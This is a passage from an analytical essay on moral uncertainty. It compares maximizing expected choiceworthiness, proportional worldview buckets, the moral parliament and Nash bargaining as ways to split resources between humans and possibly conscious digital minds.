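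Open Philanthropy also considered giving more to worldviews that other funders neglect. This matters for a single donor today because hardly anyone spends money for the sake of digital minds. Even if such a donor spent an entire budget on digital minds, their share of society's resources could remain far below 60%. The test case divides all resources at once, so there is no neglect by other funders to offset.

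### Proportionality

The simplest precise rule for filling the buckets is Proportionality: if you have *x*% credence in a moral theory, you should use *x*% of your resources as that theory recommends. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, introduce it with a case called Torn Up. Jane is going to give away her fortune. Under one theory, she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and under another, she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money according to her credences, and they derive this from Moral Marketplace Theory, a bargaining method in which each theory starts with a share of the resources equal to her credence in it.

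MEC rarely recommends such a split. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that Jane has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, and that each theory rates its own charity five times as highly per dollar as the other. If *d* is the percentage that goes to deworming, expected choiceworthiness is:

0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*

MEC therefore sends everything to deworming, for a score of 340. The proportional split scores 308, which is only about 9% less.

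In the test case, Proportionality gives humans 40%, whether *K* is 2 or a billion. It avoids fanaticism. If someone is 99.8% sure that the machines feel nothing, Proportionality gives the machines 0.2% of the resources, whereas MEC with linear welfare gives them everything. If *K* is 1,000 and the machines turn out to be conscious, that 0.2% produces twice as much welfare as humans could get from all the resources.

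But on the inclusive view, giving humans a 40% share means giving up a lot of value. The table shows what humans and digital minds get at different human shares when *K* is 1,000.

| Human share | Human welfare, linear | Human welfare, satiable | Digital welfare, if conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.91 | 999.9 |
| 0.6% | 0.006 | 0.95 | 994 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.98 | 900 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.99 | 600 |

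On the inclusive view, reserving 40% for humans gives up 400 units of digital welfare, which is 400 times the welfare humans could get from all the resources. If *K* is a billion, it is 400 million times as much. With linear welfare, the proportional split scores 360 under MEC, while giving digital minds everything scores 600. This 40% loss is much worse than Jane's 9% because, in her case, the stakes were equal under both theories and each charity did some good even under the theory that favored the other.

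If human welfare is linear, this sacrifice makes a large difference on the biological-only view, since humans keep 40% of their maximum welfare instead of almost nothing. If it is satiable, most of the sacrifice is pointless, because a share of 0.6% already gives humans 95% of their maximum. Raising the human share from 0.01% (the share in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C) to 40% adds only 0.08 units of human welfare and gives up about 5,000 units of digital welfare for each unit gained. Proportionality sets the size of a bucket without regard to how much good the last part of it does.

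Worldview diversification also does not cover choices that cannot be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that you could stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man in front of it. If you have 10% credence in a theory on which you should push him, you cannot carry out 10% of a push. The choice between allowing and banning digital minds would raise the same difficulty.

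Sometimes you can divide the resources but shouldn't. In another of their cases, floodwater threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals inside it, but if you divide the bricks between the shafts, all the animals drown. Energy is easier to divide than a flood barrier, as long as each group gets enough to survive.

### Do the arguments for splitting apply here?

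Coefficient Giving considers incommensurability the best argument for diversification. This is the idea that there may be no common scale for worldviews that differ on what kind of thing matters. The funder recognizes that this is controversial and accepts that diversifying will not maximize impact by any single standard.

Open Philanthropy shows that the choice of unit can greatly change the allocation. If the unit is an improvement to a human's life, chickens are worth something on the animal-inclusive view and nothing on the human-centric view, so even a modest credence in the animal-inclusive view sends a lot of money to chickens. If the unit is an improvement to a chicken's life, a human is worth a moderate number of chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view, so the human-centric view dominates.

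The same reversal is possible with digital minds. Suppose the biological-only view gives digital welfare a billionth of the weight of human welfare instead of none, and welfare is linear. Measured in human welfare, about 1,000 units are at stake on the inclusive view and about one on the biological-only view. Measured in digital welfare, about 1,000 units are at stake on the inclusive view and about a billion on the biological-only view. Under the digital measure, MEC gives humans everything unless credence in the biological-only view is below about one in a million.

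An argument from incommensurability works however large *K* is, because the size of *K* matters only if you can compare the views. But it may not apply to the test case, which assumes that a unit of human welfare is worth the same on both views. It is also poorly suited to cases where the only doubt is whether machines feel anything. Open Philanthropy would use ordinary expected value for the same doubt about animals.

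Some people reject animal-inclusive or long-term worldviews because they distrust explicit calculations based on poorly grounded numbers. Open Philanthropy points out that using another such calculation to assess their objection begs the question. This is a good reason to be wary of basing the whole allocation on *K*, which nobody has measured, and more so for larger and more speculative values. But it doesn't establish how large the human share should be.

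Diminishing returns provide a more precise argument. Karnofsky guesses that giving ten times as much to causes like farm animal welfare would do only about twice as much good. In a footnote to *Worldview Diversification*, he applies this to ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Dividing the money evenly does 14 units of good, 5 through the best worldview and 1 through each of the other nine. Putting it all into the best does only 10. If one unknown worldview is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, dividing the money does nearly five times as much good as backing the apparent best.

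By the same arithmetic, concentrating the money on the best worldview does more good than dividing it once that worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky says that the argument for diversifying holds only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value. In the test case, expected welfare per unit of resources is initially 600 times as high for digital minds as for humans. Even if both populations had diminishing returns at Karnofsky's rate, MEC would leave humans with only about 0.011% of the resources, enough for about 6% of their maximum welfare.

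Digital welfare may not have diminishing returns, just as Karnofsky notes that cash transfers to the global poor show little sign of them. If digital welfare keeps growing linearly with resources up to cosmic scale, diminishing returns on the human side justify only the tiny reserve that MEC gives humans when their welfare is satiable, not 40%. Coefficient Giving agrees that the argument from diminishing returns is weaker when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger. It denies being in that situation only because it thinks the worldviews are incommensurable, so its argument from diminishing returns depends on its argument from incommensurability.

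Karnofsky has another argument that needs no common scale. He imagines people with different values negotiating behind a veil of ignorance, before they know how much each of them will own. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the rest must fund the others' causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On his curve, the rich person would lose at most half of what they could have achieved, while the others would gain far more than they could have achieved alone.

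Suppose one negotiator cares about humans, another cares about digital minds, and each has an even chance of ending up in control of all resources. Without a deal, each can expect half of their best outcome. If human welfare is satiable, both can do much better by agreeing that humans get 0.01% of resources whoever wins. The first negotiator then gets 91% of their best outcome and the second gets 99.99%. The value of *K* makes no difference, because each compares the deal only with their own best outcome.

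If human welfare is linear in resources, humans and digital minds cannot both gain from a deal, because every extra percentage point for one is a point lost for the other. A deal can only replace the gamble over who takes control with a fixed split. If humans have a 40% chance of taking control and digital minds have a 60% chance, matching the credences in the test case, the only fixed split that gives each side at least its expected share is 40% for humans and 60% for digital minds. The veil of ignorance can therefore lead to Proportionality, but only if the chance of taking control matches credence, and it is hard to see why it would.

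What Open Philanthropy calls the "outlier opportunities" principle also supports reserving a small share for humans. Under this principle, you should take an opportunity to do an unusually large amount of good on one plausible worldview if you give up only a modest amount of good on another. Open Philanthropy imagines a budget of $100 million that could do 2,500 times as much good for hens as for humans, if a hen is valued at 0.5% of a human. Then someone finds a rare-disease treatment that would improve two million years of human life for $1 million. This is about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the usual ways of helping humans, but less than half as cost-effective as helping hens. Open Philanthropy still sees a strong intuitive case for paying for the treatment.

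If welfare is satiable, the first 0.01% of resources for humans is an opportunity of this kind, however large *K* is, but the next 39.99% is not. If welfare is linear, no part of the human share stands out in this way, so the principle gives no reason to start with humans.

Karnofsky also mentions option value. A funder that builds up expertise in several causes can change direction quickly if its views change. When dividing resources between humans and digital minds, keeping options open mainly means keeping humans alive, because people could copy a stored digital mind later but might have no way to bring humans back.

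Suppose welfare is linear, humans die out if they receive nothing, and someone will eventually learn for certain which view is right. Giving digital minds everything immediately has an expected value of 600. Keeping humans alive can add at most 0.4, because there is a 40% chance that only humans turn out to count, in which case they take everything back. Reserving 40% of resources for humans until then is worthwhile only if the wait takes less than about 0.17% of the total time anyone will use the resources. Reserving 0.01%, if that is enough to keep humans alive, is worthwhile for a wait of up to about 87% of that time. If *K* is a million, the 87% falls to 0.7%. Option value thus supports a small, temporary reserve for humans, which should be smaller or shorter the more efficient digital minds are.

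Karnofsky lists other practical benefits of diversification, including better recruitment, more credibility with the press and lessons shared between causes. These matter to a foundation but matter little to a civilization dividing all its resources.

A funder might also want to be certain of doing some good. Giving any share to humans achieves this, since both views count human welfare. But Karnofsky doesn't rely on this argument, because he thinks a funder should be willing to risk achieving nothing, since it suffers no special penalty for failing, unlike an investor who goes bankrupt. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) warns that someone who is risk-averse about the difference they personally make may reject an option that gives the world at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value as the alternative they choose. When all resources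 are at stake, though, failure is much like bankruptcy, because humans who give everything to machines that feel nothing can't try again.

### Where one worldview ends and the next begins

As with MEC, sizing buckets by credence gives humans the same share however finely you divide the views. If you split the inclusive view into three versions with a credence of 0.2 each, the three together still get 60%.

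This is no longer true if each worldview gets an equal bucket or a guaranteed minimum. The table shows the human share under different ways of dividing the views. In the last column, each worldview gets 10% plus a share of the rest based on its credence.

| Worldviews | By credence | Equal buckets | 10% each, then by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biological-only, one inclusive | 40% | 50% | 42% |
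| One biological-only, three inclusive | 40% | 25% | 34% |
| Two biological-only, one inclusive | 40% | 67% | 48% |

Under equal buckets, someone could therefore get more resources for digital minds by inventing new versions of the inclusive view, or more for humans by treating "machines feel nothing" and "machines' feelings don't count" as separate views. Open Philanthropy had the same problem when it merged its two long-term worldviews. Equal buckets would have cut the long-term share from a half to a third. It considered equal buckets a useful starting point but called them "blunt and unprincipled".

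Even when buckets are based on credence, the split depends on which uncertainties are handled within a bucket and which are given separate buckets. Someone who treats digital sentience as an uncertain fact within a single welfare-maximizing worldview will compare expected values inside that worldview's bucket, and with linear welfare, humans get nothing from it. Someone with the same credences who treats the two answers about digital sentience as separate worldviews gives humans 40%. When worldviews mix moral and factual assumptions, it is hard to say which person is right. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) explains that fixed buckets can also imply different exchange rates between causes from one year to the next, so that moving money between them would have done more good on both views.

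One proposal is to redraw the worldviews so that they no longer depend on whose welfare counts. Its premise is that a worldview that cares only about humans alive today has weak philosophical foundations, even though the charities in its bucket are well worth supporting. On this proposal, the real doubts are about how far to trust speculative estimates and how much good a healthy, capable person goes on to do for others. The new buckets would be for reducing suffering, reliably increasing humanity's capacity to solve problems, and pursuing long shots with enormous potential. Global health would belong in the second bucket because healthier people can contribute more to the future.

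These buckets would give the biological-only view no share of its own. Humans would qualify mainly through what they contribute. That is a reasonable basis for funding health care today but a precarious one in an economy where digital minds do most of the work. Even the bucket for increasing capacity might then go to digital minds. Critics of the proposal also object that many people fund global health because they think saving a human life is valuable in itself, whatever that person later contributes. If that belief deserves its own bucket, humans have a claim to resources even when they are no longer useful, but somebody still has to decide how much credence the belief deserves.

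## The moral parliament: voting with seats given by credence

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote on a single plan, which you then follow. The plan can be a compromise that no theory's delegates would have proposed alone. Under worldview diversification, you instead split the resources into buckets and spend each one according to a single worldview.

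Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with the philosopher Toby Ord. Bostrom's 2009 blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* gives the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates mostly get their way, but they make concessions on the issues that matter most to the utilitarians. The person might therefore donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the proposal more fully and adds a specific voting rule.

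### The imagined lottery

Proportional seats don't guarantee proportional power. If the option with the most votes wins, 60 delegates out of 100 can ignore the other 40. Heitzig and Simmons (2020) note in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* that even a faction with 49% of the seats may be unable to influence any decision.

Newberry and Ord's remedy is based on proportional chances voting, which gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In their version:

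1. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one question for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
2. Each delegate casts one vote, believing that a lottery weighted by votes will decide.
3. There is no lottery. Unknown to the delegates, you carry out the option with the most votes.

Minorities have bargaining power because the delegates believe in the lottery. A majority that expects its opponents' favorite option to win 40% of the time has a reason to offer them a compromise, as long as it prefers that compromise to the lottery. Delegates also have little reason to vote for extreme options if a compromise can satisfy both sides almost completely.

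Newberry and Ord don't hold a real lottery because it would sometimes select an option that almost everyone rejects. Members of a real parliament would notice the deception, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. Heitzig and Simmons do defend real lotteries, mainly for frequent decisions with low stakes, where luck evens out. They remark that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds becomes the household's dictator. Dividing all resources once between humans and digital minds is much closer to that choice than to a frequent, low-stakes decision.

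Newberry and Ord illustrate their method with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% in one that adds vertebrates, 10% in one that adds all animals, and 20% in an absolute ban on pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she would choose the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it and most strongly object to the pie. They can't prove this, because the result depends on how the delegates negotiate.

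### The vote on A, B and C

In the test case, a parliament of 100 has 40 biological-only delegates and 60 inclusive ones. Suppose the only options are A (everything to humans) and B (everything to digital minds). The delegates can't propose a compromise, so B wins 60 to 40 and humans get nothing.

A third option, C, gives humans 0.01%. Suppose human welfare is satiable and the efficiency ratio, *K*, is a million. (At the usual 1,000, the inclusive delegates slightly prefer C to B, so they would vote for it without a deal.) Without a deal, both sides expect a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B. The biological-only delegates value this lottery at 0.4 of their best outcome and C at about 0.9. The inclusive delegates value the lottery at 0.6 and C at 0.9999. Both sides therefore gain by agreeing to vote for C, which wins unanimously.

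The same comparison works for almost any credences. Biological-only delegates prefer C to the lottery when *q*, their chance of getting A, is below the 0.9 they get from C. Inclusive delegates prefer C when *q* is above the 0.0001 they lose under C. Both sides therefore prefer C whenever *q* is between 0.01% and 90%. Even one biological-only delegate out of 100 is enough, because for the inclusive side a 1% risk of losing everything is an expected loss 100 times as large as the loss from C.

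The table shows the human share for different agendas and numbers of seats, assuming each side votes as a bloc. The third agenda replaces C with a 10% share for humans, one of the minimums Bostrom and Shulman consider.

| Options besides A and B | 5 biological-only seats | 40 seats | 60 seats | 95 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| C (0.01% to humans) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% |
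| 10% to humans | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The options on the agenda can matter more than the seat count. With C available, increasing the biological-only seats from 5 to 60 doesn't change the human share. Replacing C with the 10% option, while keeping those seats at 40, makes the human share 1,000 times as large.

Newberry and Ord let delegates propose new options, so whoever sets the agenda could not exclude C. But delegates could also propose any other share. With 40 biological-only seats, both sides prefer any human share from almost nothing up to about 40% to the lottery. Expecting a lottery therefore gives them a reason to agree on a share in that range, but it doesn't determine which one. Formal bargaining models try to determine that.

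### When the deal fails

If human welfare is linear, the biological-only delegates reject C, and no other split is better for both sides than the lottery, as was true behind the veil of ignorance. The delegates then have nothing to gain from a deal and may as well vote for their favorites, in which case B wins and humans get nothing. But even a slight curve in human welfare makes a deal worthwhile. If human welfare is *h* to the power 0.9, both sides prefer any human share between about 36% and 40% to the lottery.

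This is a problem for the third step of the procedure. Newberry and Ord say that replacing the lottery with a count of votes still protects minorities from the majority, but it does so only if there is a compromise that both sides prefer to the lottery. Otherwise, the 40 biological-only delegates think they have a 40% chance of winning when they have none. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to formalize Bostrom's sketch, noticed the same problem with questions that have only two possible answers.

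The deception can also work against a majority. Suppose that welfare is satiable again, C is available, and there are 95 biological-only delegates. As a bloc, they would reject C, because a 95% chance of A is better for them. But the five inclusive delegates could offer to vote for C if 50 of the others do too. In a lottery, C would then have a 55% chance and A a 45% chance. That is worth about 0.952 to the biological-only side, slightly more than the 0.95 it expects without a deal. If 50 delegates accept, C gets the most votes and wins outright, and the biological-only side gets just 0.91.

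All these deals also require delegates to keep their promises. If only one biological-only delegate switches from A to C, the lottery becomes slightly worse by that delegate's own standards. Heitzig and Simmons warn that strategic voters in a plain proportional lottery will therefore stick to their favorites and ignore good compromises.

Their solution, Maximal Partial Consensus, makes the promises conditional. A voter who rates an option at 30, for example, supports it only if fewer than 30% of voters don't. If every voter gives C a rating above zero, C is certain to win, and nobody risks being the only one to compromise. Heitzig and Simmons compared voting methods in more than 2.5 million simulated group decisions, scoring each voter's satisfaction from 0% for their least preferred option to 100% for their favorite. Average satisfaction was about 67% under ordinary plurality voting, 57%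 under a plain proportional lottery and 61% under Maximal Partial Consensus, so protecting minorities lowered average satisfaction, but conditional promises made the drop smaller.

### Why higher stakes win no extra seats

The parliament avoids fanaticism because seats depend only on credence. If *K* rises from a thousand to a billion, the inclusive view still has 60 delegates, and the lottery is still worth 0.6 of its best outcome. Under MEC with linear welfare, an amplified biological-only theory with 0.1% credence raised the human share from 0 to 100%. In a parliament, that theory gets one seat in a thousand, however high the stakes are under it. Digital minds also can't gain seats by copying themselves, because delegates represent theories rather than minds.

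Stakes can still matter if the parliament makes several decisions. Delegates can give way on questions that are minor under their theory and save their bargaining power for those that are vital. The inclusive delegates might concede some farmland in return for a larger share of the energy supply. But this works only if the delegates consider the decisions together. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that taking them separately can produce circular preferences, or a series of choices that is worse by every theory's standards than another available series.

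When the parliament faces a single decision between two options, stakes have no influence. It then behaves like My Favourite Theory. A commenter in the online discussion objects that a slightly more probable theory can prevail over one with far more at stake. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) demonstrates this using a system in which theories spend votes from a limited budget. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the most credence won regardless of the stakes. When a second problem with unknown stakes was due to follow, theories saved votes if the first had low stakes, so stakes affected the outcome.

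A single vote between A and B would be a bad way to divide the world's resources, because the inclusive view would win with 51% credence even if digital minds were only 1% more efficient than humans.

### Compromises that MEC misses

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. They plot each option on a graph, with its choiceworthiness on one theory along one axis and on a second theory along the other. Option A is excellent on the first theory and barely tolerable on the second, and option B is the reverse. Many people would prefer an option that is reasonably good on both.

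MEC treats options as equally good if they lie on the same straight line, whose slope depends on the credences and on how you compare the theories. The best option is the first one this line touches as you slide it inwards from far out on the graph. If a compromise lies below the line joining A and B, the sliding line always touches A or B first. If it lies above the line joining A and B, MEC chooses it only for some slopes of the sliding line, and Newberry and Ord think this range is usually narrow.

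In the test case with linear welfare, every split lies on the line between A and B. With satiable welfare, C is far above the line, and the range is wide, since MEC stops favoring C only when *K* exceeds about 15,200. The parliament still chooses C even then, so its advantage is keeping the compromise when digital minds are extremely efficient.

Newberry and Ord suggest that some parliaments could also choose compromises below the line. Their own voting rule wouldn't do this if the delegates maximize expected value. The imagined lottery between A and B is a point on the line, and every point below the line is worse than the lottery for at least one side, which would refuse it. The delegates would accept such a compromise only if they disliked risk or thought a guaranteed compromise was fairer than a gamble.

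### How much the voting rule matters

The *Moral Parliament Tool*, made by the research organization Rethink Priorities, lets users build a parliament and see how it would spend a charitable budget. Users choose worldviews and assign delegates to each. Each worldview has scores from 0 to 1 for how much weight it gives to such things as different species, present and future individuals, pleasure, justice and avoiding risk. The tool also contains 19 hypothetical projects, each with a profile of who and what it benefits, a scale (how much good it would do if it succeeded and everything it did counted as valuable), and chances of success, failure and backfiring. The tool uses these inputs to calculate how valuable each project is under each worldview. The user then chooses a rule for combining the results.

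Rethink Priorities built one parliament to represent the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so about two thirds of the delegates are utilitarians of various kinds. All the delegates choose among nine projects, three each for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

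The tool's developers, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, ran a second experiment in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*. They gave six worldviews equal representation in a parliament that divided a COVID-19 grant among five projects. The table shows the published results for both parliaments, with a dash where a rule has none.

| Rule | How it works | Effective altruism parliament | COVID-19 parliament |
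|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The worldview with the most delegates decides | Catastrophic risks | No result, as all six tie |
| MEC | Highest average value, weighted by delegates | Shrimp welfare and AI | All to vaccine research |
| Ranked choice | Eliminates the least popular project until one has a majority | All to shrimp welfare | – |
| Borda | Projects earn points for high rankings | – | All to vaccine outreach |
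| Approval | Picks the allocation that most delegates find good enough | Spread across causes | Vaccine research and outreach |
| Moral Marketplace | Each worldview spends its own share | Spread very widely | Spread widely, with nothing for mask enforcement |
| Nash bargaining | Starts from those shares, then allows mutual improvements | Spread very widely | Spread widely, with nothing for mask enforcement |
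| Maximin | Does the best for the least satisfied worldview | – | Spread almost evenly |

Each column uses the same worldviews and projects, so the differences within it come entirely from the rule. Approval voting gave the whole COVID-19 grant to two projects even though only half the delegates approved of that allocation. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, bargaining rules are also less affected by changes in the parliament's membership, because a small minority still controls some of the budget.

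The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to claims about scale. One of the hypothetical projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises awareness of threats to human existence. With every worldview equally represented, it initially does poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When its scale is multiplied by ten, MEC and Nash bargaining favor it, but approval voting still does not. The final allocation can therefore depend on stakes even when the distribution of seats does not.

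The split under maximin can depend heavily on how you measure each view's satisfaction. In the test case, the biological-only view never scores higher than the inclusive view, because both count human welfare and only the inclusive view adds digital welfare. If you compare raw scores, maximin therefore maximizes the biological-only score, which means giving humans everything. If you instead measure each view's satisfaction as a fraction of its own best outcome, humans get about 50% with linear welfare and 3.3% with satiable welfare.

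The results also depend on input scores that Rethink Priorities' team debated for many hours and found difficult to agree on. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that the tool may misrepresent worldviews with absolute prohibitions, since it treats every moral consideration as something to add or subtract. This could affect how it represents a biological-only view based on human rights rather than human welfare.

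### The objection that the method is underspecified

Bostrom described his original model as "a bit under-determined". In a later comment, he said that the delegates shouldn't be allowed to blackmail one another, but that he had no full definition of blackmail and no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord supply a voting rule and leave the agenda to common sense. They also leave open how much to decide at once, from one meal to every choice in a lifetime. Deciding more at once leaves more room for compromise but makes it harder to work out what the delegates would agree to.

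Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying the method may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government, since real parliaments differ in almost every respect and every voting system has theoretical defects. But they regard this as a challenge to overcome rather than a decisive objection. They also consider the parliament's flexibility an advantage, because it can serve as a common framework for comparing other methods. For instance, My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power, and MEC is one in which delegates honestly score every option and the highest total wins.

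This reply is reasonable if someone is using the parliament to think through a personal decision. Kira can imagine the debate, notice that nobody hates the curry, and order it. The reply is less convincing for dividing resources between humans and digital minds, where the unspecified details determine most of the answer. Common sense may be enough to put C on the agenda, but it isn't enough to determine whether the delegates should settle on 0.01%, 10% or 39%.

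## Bargaining between moral views

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, studies which deal people should reach when several deals would leave all of them better off. In the moral parliament, both sides may prefer any split that gives humans between almost nothing and about 40% of the resources over the imagined lottery, but the procedure doesn't determine which of these splits they should choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose dropping the voting. They treat each moral theory as a negotiator who cares only about what that theory values, and use a standard rule to work out which deal the negotiators would make.

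The rule needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome assumed if bargaining fails. A negotiator's gain from a deal is how much better it is than the disagreement point by the standards of that negotiator's theory. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the deal with the largest product of gains. To take account of credences, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to the power of the credence in that theory:

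(gain on view 1)^(credence in view 1) × (gain on view 2)^(credence in view 2) × …

Multiplying the gains favors balanced deals. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare a deal that gives each of two equally weighted negotiators a gain of 4 with one that gives them gains of 2 and 6. Both deals total 8, but the products are 16 and 12, so the first deal is chosen. The second product is lower because, compared with the first deal, one negotiator's gain is halved while the other's rises by only half.

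Nash proved in 1950 that the unweighted version is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the rule never picks a deal if another is better for somebody and worse for nobody.
- **Symmetry:** negotiators in identical positions do equally well.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing a deal that would not have won changes nothing.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all of one negotiator's scores by a positive number changes nothing.

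The credence-weighted version also avoids My Favourite Theory's problem with counting views. If you split a view into identical copies, their exponents add up to the original credence and the result stays the same.

### The split when both views are linear

Suppose that each view's disagreement point is its own worst outcome. For the biological-only view, this is humans getting nothing, so its gain is just *h*, the human share. For the inclusive view, it is humans getting everything, which is worth 1. A split is worth *h* + *K*(1 − *h*), so the gain is (*K* − 1)(1 − *h*). The best split maximizes:

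*h*^*q* × (*K* − 1)^*p* × (1 − *h*)^*p*

The middle factor is the same for every split, so it doesn't affect which split is best. A small increase in the human share *h* raises the first factor by a proportion *q*/*h* per unit and lowers the last by *p*/(1 − *h*). These two proportions are equal at the best split, which gives *h* = *q*. Humans therefore get 40%, whether digital minds are twice as efficient as humans or a billion times as efficient.

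This is an instance of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1, which covers two theories with opposite preferences over two options and any mixture of them. If the disagreement point combines each theory's worst outcome, the Nash solution is as good for each theory as a "random dictator" lottery, in which each theory's chance of deciding alone equals your credence in it. When welfare is linear in resources, a 40% chance of getting everything is worth the same to the biological-only negotiator as a certain 40% share.

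Nash bargaining can thus justify splitting resources even without diminishing returns, which MEC cannot do unless the options tie.

### Why an easily satisfied view gets less

If human welfare is satiable, the biological-only negotiator's gain is *h* to the power 0.01. Raising this to the power *q* gives *h*^(0.01*q*), so satiability has the same effect as dividing the credence in the biological-only view by 100. Leaving aside the tiny contribution of human welfare to the inclusive view's score, the best split is:

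*h* = 0.01*q* / (0.01*q* + *p*) = 0.004 / 0.604 ≈ 0.66%

The two negotiators have very different amounts to gain by holding out. Suppose one demands 40% of resources for humans and the other, the inclusive negotiator, offers 0.66%. The offer already secures 95% of maximum human welfare and the full demand would secure 99%, so holding out for the full demand is worthwhile only if the risk of ending up with nothing is below about 4%. The inclusive negotiator gets 60% of the best outcome by giving in and over 99% by prevailing, and so can accept a risk of up to about 40%.

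Economists call someone with a curve like the satiable one risk-averse, because they prefer a certain share to a gamble with the same average share. In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that a more risk-averse negotiator does worse in Nash bargaining over the division of a fixed stock. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, explain this in terms of elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which a negotiator's gain rises when their share rises by 1%. A negotiator with a higher elasticity at the point of agreement gets a better deal. In the test case, the elasticity is 1 for linear human welfare and 0.01 for satiable welfare.

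The result is fragile. Rausser and Simon show that one negotiator can be more risk-averse than another about nearly every gamble and still get a better deal against every opponent, provided the exceptions involve a breakdown in negotiations or outcomes about as bad. Humans' bargaining position therefore depends more on how much they would mind losing everything than on how little they would gain from a second galaxy.

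The result also changes if the deals are risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) finds that risk aversion can help a negotiator when a deal might leave them worse off than no deal, because a cautious person needs better terms to accept it. This might apply to a deal that gave humans a generous share but put them at some risk of extinction, if humans would survive without a deal.

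Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, objects to any penalty for risk-averse theories, because he sees no reason why the way a theory treats risk should affect how much money it receives. He imagines a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favors global health and 40% in one that favors future generations. If both theories value money linearly, Nash bargaining gives global health 60% of the money. If the global health theory instead values money by its square root, which makes it risk-averse, global health's share falls to about 50% with a random dictator as the disagreement point, and to 43% with worst outcomes as the disagreement point.

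The objection about the curves is a good one. The scores in Nash bargaining represent how a theory ranks gambles, and they need not measure how much good each additional dollar does. Two biological-only theories could agree completely about how much good each share would do for humans and differ only in how cautious they are, yet the more cautious one would get less. The objection is weaker if the curve does measure welfare, as in the test case. There, humans get a smaller share because additional resources do them little good, and 0.66% still gives them 95% of their maximum.

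### What happens if the talks fail

Real negotiators can often predict what will happen if they walk away. When the bargaining is between moral theories in one person's head, there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the method work well. The table shows the human share for each of the candidates they list and for Moral Marketplace Theory (MMT), with *K* at 1,000.

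| If the talks fail | Human share, linear | Human share, satiable | Human welfare, satiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each view gets its worst outcome | 40% | 0.66% | 95% |
| Each view gets its worst undominated outcome | 40% | 7.2% | 97% |
| A random dictator gives everything to one side | 40% | 0.46% | 95% |
| A random dictator picks any split | 40% | 5.8% | 97% |
| Each view spends the share it owns (MMT) | 40% | 40% | 99% |
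| Humans keep everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first five rows agree when welfare is linear but differ by a factor of almost 90 when it is satiable, even though the credences and views are the same in both cases.

The second row excludes splits that are worse on both views than some other split, so that, as with rescaling, they don't affect the result. In the satiable case, these are human shares below about 0.0009%. The worst remaining outcome gives humans 89% of their maximum welfare, so the biological-only negotiator has less to lose if bargaining fails and can ask for ten times as much.

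The two random-dictator rows differ for the same reason. If the inclusive view wins, humans get nothing in the first row and 0.0009%, the share that is best under that view, in the second. Both of the higher figures depend on *K* and on the satiable curve at extremely small shares, where the curve is least believable. If *K* is a million, the best reserve for humans under the inclusive view is even smaller, and the figure in the second row falls from 7.2% to 4.4%.

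In the last row, failure to agree means doing nothing, which is another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's suggestions. Doing nothing would leave humans owning practically everything, as they do today, so the biological-only negotiator would have no reason to give up any part of a single pool of resources. If digital minds already controlled 90%, the inclusive negotiator could likewise refuse to let humans have more than 10%. In both cases, your credence in each view would not affect how the pool is divided.

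On the satiable view, these differences matter much less to humans than to digital minds. Moving from the third row to the fifth raises human welfare from 95% to 99% of its maximum but cuts digital welfare from more than 99% to 60%. Someone confident that human welfare is satiable could reasonably choose a disagreement point that leaves humans with less, but someone who fears that it is linear has more reason to want a guaranteed share for humans.

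### Giving each view its own property

MMT, which Kaczmarek and colleagues propose, guarantees such a share by treating each theory as the owner of resources in proportion to your credence in it. The theories can trade. If they make no deal, each spends its own share, which is the disagreement point. Plant (2022) had already explored a version of this idea in *Wheeling and dealing*.

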